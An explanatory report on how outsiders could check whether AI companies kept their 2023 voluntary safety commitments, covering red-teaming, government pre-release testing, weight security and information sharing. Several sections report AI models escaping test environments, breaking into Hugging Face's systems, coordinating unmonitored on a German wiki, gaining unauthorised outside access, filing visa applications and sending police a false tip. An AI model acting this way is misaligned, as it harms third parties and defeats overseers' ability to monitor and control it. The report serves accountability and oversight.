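Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the narrower complaint that the company had not been clear enough about backing away from its commitment to test fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a developer has trained further. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it.

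Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. In August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter about the release, signed by politicians among others, calling on Google to clarify its commitment. In September, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind was breaking its promises by releasing models in a novel way.

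The sixth pledge sets no deadline for publication, so a late report is harder to call a breach than a missing one. But a company that publishes its results weeks after a launch may have run some of the tests after the launch too, and an inspector couldn't tell from a report that gives no dates.

### Britain's promises of early access

The British government tried to get access to the models so that it would not have to rely on companies' reports. In June 2023, a month before the White House announcement, Prime Minister Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) contains no further terms. Because the commitment was to "early or priority" access, a company could have met it by giving officials priority access to a model that was already on sale.

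Sunak went further that November, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to City A.M.'s *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, he complained that until then only the developers had tested the safety of new models, and announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test them together before release. The same day, the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the new institute would test frontier models before and after release. The announcement included warm statements from the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, but none of those three mentioned handing over a model before launch.

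The written terms were much softer than the speech. The UK government's press release (2023) said the parties recognised that both governments and companies had a crucial role in testing, before and after deployment. The chair's statement from the session, also published by the UK government (2023), referred to working towards shared testing methods and developing common standards "in due course". UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

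By spring 2024 the arrangement seemed to be failing. Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Others at the companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower releases.

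A participant in an online discussion wrote that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had told them privately that Politico's article was very wrong and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. These people reportedly couldn't say more because information about unreleased models was secret. The denials are second-hand and anonymous, so they deserve less weight than a newspaper's report, but Politico also relied on unnamed sources.

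It is also unclear which companies had promised what. Sunak's June speech named three companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to pre-release access, and wrote in May 2024 that three of the four major developers had failed to provide it. Politico's list of companies that had not given access included Meta, which neither Sunak nor the Institute had named. In comments below the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, one contributor concluded that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but had not violated any specific written commitment. Another suspected that there had never been more than the vague statement from the summit. None of the companies quoted in Politico's report denied that an agreement existed, which makes the first view somewhat more likely.

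The British government could have cleared up much of this uncertainty by publishing a list of the models it had tested before release. The need to protect details of an unreleased model is a good reason to stay silent until the launch, but a much weaker one afterwards. The companies might have objected, and the institute had reason to listen because it depended on their goodwill. TIME magazine later confirmed that Google DeepMind, which had previously cooperated with the institute, did not give it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's release.

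### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

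NIST presented the evaluations as building on the voluntary commitments, but did not mention checking whether the companies had kept them. The purpose was joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier developers.

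The programme grew under President Trump. In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. The new agreements allow developers to supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This helps testers because when a model with its usual safeguards refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer.

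### What a test of the model can establish

When a government institute tests a new model, officials learn about the model but can only guess at what the company did. If the institute finds nothing dangerous, the company may have tested the model thoroughly and fixed problems, or it may have done no testing and been lucky that the model wasn't capable enough to be a threat. If the institute finds something alarming, the company may have missed it through careless work, or found it months earlier and decided to go ahead anyway, which the pledge allows.

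Governments can use test results to make better guesses. If an institute finds a serious flaw within an hour and the system card doesn't mention it, either the company's red-teaming or its reporting was probably poor. If the institute repeats a test from the card and gets the same result, the company probably did run that test. An institute that tests a model before release can also confirm firsthand that some external testing took place, when it happened and how long it lasted. That covers one part of the pledge for one model, but leaves the company's internal work and the work of its other outside experts unexamined.

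The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed dozens of people working on evaluations and found problems even with what the tests reveal about models. Testers could usually only send prompts through the developer's interface, and could not examine the training data. Developers can also make a model look better by training it on the test questions. Testers may also evaluate one version while the public gets another, a risk the Ada researchers called "bait-and-switch". Ordinary late changes can cause this even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. To rule it out, an inspector would have to match the tested version with the released one, which requires the company's records.

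The British government acknowledged some of these limits from the start. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in November 2023 that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not "hold responsibility for any release decisions". The Ada researchers thought this limited role was a mistake. They wanted the institute to have legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block dangerous releases, as medicines regulators can. The power to demand documents would have been the most useful for checking the 2023 pledge, because test plans and release decisions are written down.

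### The 2026 review window

President Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal officials another way to access unreleased models, again with the developer's consent. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, based on a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

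An earlier draft of the order had a review window of up to 90 days, but industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The current window is at most 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies don't have to wait for officials to finish, and that the government gets no veto. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed mandatory clearance without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped an attempt.

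The voluntary review programme gives officials only a limited way to check the red-teaming pledge. It covers cyber capabilities, one of the five risk areas, and lets officials test a model but does not require the company to share its own test records. The Congressional Research Service suggests that participating companies could face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. If officials ask those questions, they could compare a company's results with their own, which would be considerably better than reading system cards. But a company that expected awkward questions could stay out. Meta had not joined by late June, when the White House was urging it to do so, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026).

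Some critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable for 19 days. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after the administration gave its approval in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only".

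That conclusion plausibly describes the pressure on companies, since a developer that had watched a rival's models go offline would think hard before turning officials away. But the power to delay a launch is different from a right to audit. The government showed that it could keep a product off the market, which gave it strong leverage to request test records. There is no public evidence that it used that leverage to find out whether Anthropic or OpenAI had red-teamed their models as promised in 2023.

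The public may never learn what the reviewers find. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the detailed framework for the reviews by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that takes part must show officials its own red-teaming records or only the model.

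## Could anyone tell whether model weights were kept secure?

As far as the public record shows, nobody outside the companies could tell whether model weights were kept secure. A government institute's tests of what a new model can do don't show which employees could steal a copy of it.

### What the companies promised to protect

The third pledge, as the White House published it, has three parts: restricting model weights to staff who need access, setting up a programme to detect insider threats, and storing and using the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". Insider threats come from people who already have legitimate access, such as an employee who takes a bribe.

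The White House did not define "appropriately", and how much security is appropriate depends on the attacker. Defences that would stop an amateur hacker would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

The pledge covers "unreleased" weights, which most naturally includes the weights of any model that customers can use online but cannot download, such as the models behind ChatGPT. If the word covered only models not yet on sale, the duty to protect the weights would end at launch, even though they would still be just as useful to a thief. Weights that a company has published, as Meta did with Llama, fall outside the pledge on either reading.

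A theft is permanent because weights are a file that can be copied. A company can shut down its own service within minutes, but it cannot reach a copy on someone else's computer. Whoever holds that copy can run it without the company's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. The thief also avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. A report on protecting weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for running a model of that kind.

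According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked by 2024 and could not be recovered. It cited a Meta model in March 2023 and one from Mistral, a French developer, in January 2024. Neither leak tested the pledge, because Meta had not yet signed it and Mistral never did.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

A well-run company doesn't disclose which software guards the weights, who holds the keys or how quickly anyone responds to an alarm, because those details would help an attacker. Its silence looks the same as that of a badly run company, which has nothing good to report. Wang and colleagues, using only the companies' public documents, gave the 16 signatories an average of 17 per cent on this pledge, but they accept that security concerns may explain some of the missing information.

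They also think that companies could probably reveal somewhat more without weakening their security. That seems right, since a company could announce that an outside firm had tested its defences, or give a rough number of employees with access to the weights, without helping a thief much. But readers would still have to rely on the company's word.

The best reason to trust a company's word that its weights are secure is self-interest. Weights are among the most valuable things an AI developer owns, and no company wants a rival to get the product of a $78 million training run. But the company would bear only part of the damage from a theft. If a stolen model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the company's security budget. RAND similarly notes that if these decisions are left to a company's own security team, the team's peculiar view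 of the risks could affect many people outside the company.

The usual solution is a confidential inspection, in which someone both sides trust examines the defences, keeps the details secret and reports only whether they meet a standard. The White House did not set up such an inspection in 2023.

### How the Pentagon inspects its suppliers

The Pentagon has the same problem with its contractors. Thousands of private firms hold sensitive but unclassified defence information on their own computers, and none of them should publish how they protect it. The Pentagon addresses this with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels.

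At level 2, a firm has to meet the 110 requirements of a federal standard called NIST SP 800-171, including rules on who can log in, what activity the firm logs and how it responds to an intrusion. The firm can assess itself for some contracts. For others, an accredited private assessor reads the firm's policies and records, interviews its staff and tests whether the controls work. At level 3, government assessors check a further set of requirements. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior official has to affirm every year that the firm still complies.

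The Pentagon learns whether the firm passed, but the public does not see the findings. A firm without the required certificate generally cannot win the contract.

Much of this would also apply to model weights. RAND says developers need, among other measures, those in NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent to protect weights against criminals and insiders, and it recommends those in CMMC level 3 as a later step. It expects most security experts to recognise most of the 38 methods of attack it lists, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. An inspector of weight security could therefore come from an ordinary security background, unlike someone judging tests for biological weapons.

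The incentive for defence contractors to admit assessors is harder to copy, because they do it to win contracts and the White House attached no contract to the 2023 commitments. It might have used federal software purchases as an incentive, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell to federal agencies. An existing defence cybersecurity (CMMC) certificate would not have shown that model weights were secure, because it covers the systems that hold defence information, and a company may well keep its weights elsewhere.

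### What an inspector could test

RAND's report would have given such an inspector a good starting list. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and from government, and then defined five security levels according to the attacker that a system could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target.
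- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
- Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The third pledge does not match any single level. An "appropriately secure environment" could mean anything from level 1 to level 5. Basic limits on access to sensitive files appear at level 1, but an insider-threat programme appears only at level 3. RAND warns that level 2 leaves out insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore have competent modern security and still not meet the insider part of the pledge.

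The table pairs each part of the pledge with some of RAND's measures and with tests that an inspector might plausibly run.

| Part of the pledge | Measures on RAND's list | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Access logs (level 1); hardware security keys for sensitive actions (level 2); approval by more than one person (level 3) | Compare the accounts that can reach the weights with the staff list, and see whether people who changed jobs lost their access |
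| Insider-threat programme | The programme itself, automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, and red teams that play the insider (all level 3) | Have a trusted employee try to copy a dummy file, and time the response |
| Secure environment | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of copies (level 2); software that lets staff use weights without easily copying them (level 3) | Search laptops and the network for stray copies, and look for large outgoing transfers |

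Large weight files make theft easier for an inspector to detect. According to RAND, the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a thief who sends them over a network has to move a conspicuous amount of data. A model's design is much smaller, and an engineer can steal it by memorizing it.

RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that a fixed list can distract a company from its own weak points. Its experts agreed much more about what amateurs, criminals and insiders can do than about what states can do. An inspector could therefore probably judge fairly firmly whether a company had reached level 3, but with much less certainty whether it had reached level 4 or 5.

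The public has no such verdict on any signatory, only informed guesses. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing RAND's level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4, but said this was "not publicly stated anywhere". If the estimate is right, some signatories may still have been building the insider protections they promised in 2023, though a company can run an insider-threat programme before it meets the rest of level 3.

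### The incidents that became public

Without inspections, outsiders have had to learn about signatories' security from its failures. Four incidents have become public in some detail, with no public evidence that any involved model weights.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from an employees' discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April, three months before the company signed the pledge, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

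The public found out in July 2024, more than a year later, because two people described the incident anonymously to the New York Times. The Star also ran the report, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed safety work at OpenAI, warned the board in a memo that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal and said it disagreed with many of his later claims.

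The executives may have judged the hacker correctly, but the case shows that such judgements are left to the company's own executives. The third pledge would not have changed this, because it includes no duty to report a breach to anyone.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about a failed attack. The company announced that a suspected China-based group had emailed malicious attachments to its staff, and that its security controls had blocked them (Fortune, October 2024). Companies have more reason to publicise attacks they stop than attacks that succeed, so their announcements are a poor guide to how often attackers succeed.

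The public learned of the Google case in March 2024, when the Justice Department unsealed the indictment of Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at the company, on the day of his arrest. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

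The stolen material described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that runs its supercomputers. The department did not list weights among the stolen trade secrets. Even so, this case bears most directly on the pledge, because the pledge uses a company's own trade-secret protection as its standard. A Google employee had been moving trade secrets out of the company for most of a year, and the uploads ended only three months before Google signed. Google may have tightened its controls afterwards, and weights are much harder to smuggle out than documents. An inspector would have wanted to know when Google first noticed the uploads and what it changed.

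The October 2026 case at OpenAI is still before the courts. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. It identified one of its engineers as the suspect, dismissed him and went to the FBI, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He was arrested on 9 October, and the case became public four days later through a criminal complaint that did not name OpenAI. The company then confirmed its involvement and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

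The evidence about OpenAI's security is mixed. By its own account, the company found the device within days of its installation, and it quickly identified a suspect. But according to the complaint, security footage had shown the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to enter it. ABC News does not report why anyone looked behind the television. The discovery would count in OpenAI's favour if an insider-threat programme led staff to the device, but not if someone came across it by chance, such as while fixing a cable.

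The public learned of an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems because the intruders announced it. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, said that its AI agents had entered the systems through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The systems handled sales, human resources and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post article, lists salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages among the material the agents reached.

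Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of internal information, but said that model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. It also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which implies that it missed the rest. Both companies have a motive to present the incident in their own favor, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has to reassure its customers. An inspector could settle the most important question, whether anyone reached the weights, by reading the access logs, but the public has only Anthropic's statement.

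### What an incident can show

A breach doesn't always mean that a company's security was weak. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in their defences. A breach is stronger evidence of weak security if a competent company should have stopped the attack, so almost a year of unauthorised uploads is more worrying than one hidden recorder that the targeted company found within days. Good monitoring can even make a company look worse, because it detects intrusions that a careless rival would miss.

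The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Outsiders would probably have heard if someone had stolen a signatory's weights and posted them online, as they did with Meta and Mistral, but a government that stole weights would have good reason to use them secretly.

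## Could anyone tell whether companies shared what they knew?

Outsiders could tell which companies had joined a forum for sharing safety information, but not whether a company had passed on the warnings that mattered. Recipients have copies of the warnings they get, which makes this pledge look easier to check than weight security, but they have no record of any that a company decided not to send.

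### What the pledge asks for

The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing what they knew, including about "emergent" capabilities, which are abilities a model develops without anyone planning them. Their one definite duty is to set up or join a forum. The White House text does not specify which findings they must share, which agency must receive them, or by when.

A company could join a forum in its first week and send an engineer to every meeting on red-teaming guidelines. If it discovered a year later that its newest model gave useful help with making a biological weapon, and told nobody, it would still have done the one definite thing it promised. It could also argue that the guidelines were a step toward sharing. Most people would say the company had broken its promise, but it would be hard to identify which words of the pledge it had violated.

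The pledge covers more models than most of the others do, because the scope clause limits only pledges that mention particular models and this one mentions none. A company therefore cannot excuse its silence about a model by arguing that it was behind the frontier.

Wang and colleagues turned the pledge into four yes-or-no questions: whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with governments, whether it has a forum for doing so, and whether that forum shares information on risks. A yes meant only that the company's public documents showed some sharing. The researchers had no list of what each company knew, so they could not tell whether it had shared everything important.

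### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in July 2023, the same month they signed the commitments. Amazon and Meta joined later. These six companies also had the highest overall scores in Wang and colleagues' study. They may take the pledges more seriously than the other signatories do, or they may simply publish more.

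The Frontier Model Forum's members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's launch. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Rivals that exchange confidential information have to be careful about antitrust law. The Forum had also tried out briefings on lessons from members' publications, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

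The agreement is more precise than the pledge. It covers flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or cyber attacks. But it is voluntary, and only members receive the information. Ten of the pledge's 16 signatories were not members, and no government was a member.

The public gets only a short progress report. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds covered. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, none of which is obviously a warning about a dangerous new ability. The Forum did not reveal how many items members had exchanged, or whether all six had contributed.

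In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) described the first year of information sharing between member firms as promising and credited it with concrete safety improvements. It also listed nine purposes for which a company may use the information it receives, such as improving safeguards or designing better tests, but telling a government is not one of them. The full agreement may allow this, but the companies have not published it. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that outsiders therefore can't see how anyone will enforce the agreement, "if at all". Almost three years after its members had promised to work toward sharing information with governments, the Forum was still only exploring how to do so, although each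 member could brief officials on its own.

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A collection of working jailbreaks would help people misuse the models, and a company's lawyers will more readily approve sending a finding to five rivals than publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies will share less if they fear that doing so could expose them to penalties. That seems right, and it is a real drawback of letting regulators inspect the exchange. But these reasons don't explain why the Forum publishes no totals. The number of warnings that members exchanged in a year, by category, would not help an attacker.

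### The consortium and private briefings

When Miller asked the original signatories in November 2024 how they were keeping their promises, the companies mentioned the Forum and the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST set up the consortium so that companies, universities and other groups could help the American safety institute develop methods for measuring and managing AI risks. Members contribute expertise to joint work and NIST publishes guidance, so a company can be a useful member without telling NIST what it found in its own models.

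The other examples were similar. Amazon had helped host workshops on biological risks and on outside testing. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had representatives on a United Nations advisory body. Google had contributed tools to a public research project. These activities plausibly spread knowledge about AI safety, but they don't show that any company warned anyone about a particular danger.

Companies also brief agencies privately. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these exchanges may be informal, and that the two sides may decide together what is useful to share. The agency receives whatever the company brings, and usually nobody publishes anything.

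Anthropic did give Miller some detail about one exchange. Before Anthropic launched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British safety institute tested the model and sent its results to the American institute. The information came from the government's own testers, under the kind of testing agreement described earlier, so Anthropic could not leave anything out of the results. But the testers may not have found everything Anthropic knew about the model.

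### Five findings and two reports

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds five dangerous abilities. The model can break into a common type of server, write malicious software that evades detection, help a novice grow a pathogen, copy itself to a rented computer, and recognise when someone is testing it. The company reports the first two to a government agency.

The agency's file contains two of the company's five findings, just as it would if the company had found only two. The company can truthfully say that it shares safety information with the government, and officials can confirm this, but the public learns nothing about any of the five findings.

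Suppose the company also tells the other members of the Frontier Model Forum about the malicious software and the pathogen. Between them, the agency and the other members now know about three of the five abilities, but neither knows what the other was told. Only the company can combine the two lists, and only the company knows about the remaining two abilities.

The agency could test the model itself. If its testers found the pathogen problem, they would know that the company's report was incomplete, but not whether the company hid the problem or missed it. To find out, someone would have to compare the company's internal record of test results with its record of what it sent out. The comparison is simple if the company keeps good records, but whoever makes it needs the right to audit them.

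A company that found five dangerous abilities and reported only two would not necessarily have broken its pledge. It might still be confirming the other three, and it promised only to "work toward" sharing. Counting reports would also be a bad substitute for an audit, because a company that reported all five would look more dangerous than one that found the same five and reported two.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

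On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that someone had broken into its systems but did not say who. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. The models had left a test environment before breaking in.

It is unclear how OpenAI learned of the intrusion. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but also that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI had noticed something odd on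 its own network without connecting it to Hugging Face. The difference matters because a company deserves more credit for finding and reporting a problem than for confirming one the victim has already announced.

The government seems to have learned of OpenAI's role at about the same time as everyone else. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, "was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure". The quote does not make clear who briefed him or whether the briefing came before OpenAI published the disclosure. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees after the announcement. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were also publicly demanding more detail.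 OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August.

OpenAI's disclosure left out a related incident. That spring, its agents had written thousands of posts on a disused German wiki, using it as a message board. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that outside researchers found the posts by searching the open web. The researchers published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had reportedly known about the posts for weeks.

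OpenAI said in its defence that it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, and not as a security incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, because the posts did no measurable harm. But the 2023 pledge names "emergent" capabilities, and agents that coordinate without instructions are a fairly clear example. OpenAI may have told other companies or an agency in confidence, and the public would not know.

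The episode also shows that a recipient with unusually good access can miss things. OpenAI had brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved during the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, writes that OpenAI excluded the wiki from what the groups could investigate, and concludes that AI companies cannot be the ones to decide whether to disclose such events.

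After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether it had told any government body, affected party or the public. An agency would need to ask the same questions about the five abilities, because they cover both how much there was to report and how much was disclosed. Casar wrote on 2 September that Anthropic's reply had answered neither question and that the company had not handed over its logs.

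A company can also fail to report something because it doesn't know about it. The count of three cases that Anthropic announced on 30 July was too low, even if the company gave it honestly. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026. Its first search had missed some of the relevant records, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR to review. The outside review therefore helped correct the count before METR had reported anything.

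By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents of problematic behaviour, many of them not yet public, according to unnamed sources cited in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). The figure includes tests in which staff deliberately tried to make models misbehave, and most of the cases had caused no known harm outside the companies. An agency that received every case would struggle to find the serious ones. Somebody has to decide which incidents are worth reporting, and OpenAI had just published its own reporting framework, along with six more incidents.

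### The October directive

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said the model had not hacked the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

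The State Department had been receiving these applications since May, but there is no public sign that anyone there knew their source until Anthropic contacted the department. An agency can have evidence of an incident and still need the company's help to recognise it.

The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, responded with a statement addressed to all AI companies. They told companies to:

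- disclose incidents involving their models immediately
- repair any harm
- cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement
- put safeguards in place so that the failures do not happen again

"This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote.

The statement probably isn't legally binding, although it is worded as an order. The task force cited no statute giving it power over private companies. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord that six companies had signed ten days earlier. That accord is voluntary, and most AI companies had not signed it. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face.

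The task force also did not define an incident, so a company could reasonably be unsure whether a case like the German wiki counted. "Immediately" could mean right after the event or right after the company discovered it, and for the first visa application those dates were more than four months apart. Companies also lacked a finished system for sending in reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and assigned one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, to build one. According to a White House account, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. In November, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still described an incident-reporting regime as something Congress could create, although some state and European rules already set deadlines for reports.

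A large developer would still be unwise to ignore the directive. The FTC chair helps lead the task force, and his agency can demand documents. The government had also kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days that summer. This pressure probably works best on incidents the government is likely to hear about anyway. If a company is confident that nobody else will find out, the directive may even make silence more tempting, because Anthropic came forward on its own and was publicly rebuked for it.

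The directive is also narrower than the 2023 pledge, which covers both incidents and dangerous abilities that a company finds in its own tests before anything goes wrong. The directive covers only incidents, so the company with five findings could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

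## What did journalists and researchers find when they checked from outside?

Journalists and researchers found plenty of evidence that companies kept some pledges, such as reporting what a model can do, but very little for others, especially securing model weights. They had no right to inspect anything, so journalists sent the companies questions and researchers read what the companies had published. This meant the companies largely decided what evidence outsiders saw.

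### Two questionnaires

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each of the eight pledges. All except Inflection answered. Wang and colleagues write in their own study that she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

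The magazine also asked outside experts for their views, including Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan. She thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI and wanted the United States to regulate them (Hindi, 2024, *Hickok*).

Four months later Miller repeated the exercise for MLex, a news service that covers regulation. All seven companies said they tested their systems internally and externally, though Inflection said so only in its general statement. The others also described investments in cybersecurity and extra measures against insider threats. Readers could look up some of their examples. Google had run the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge, a competition to find blind spots in how image generators handle harmful requests, and Microsoft had published its first report on responsible AI that May.

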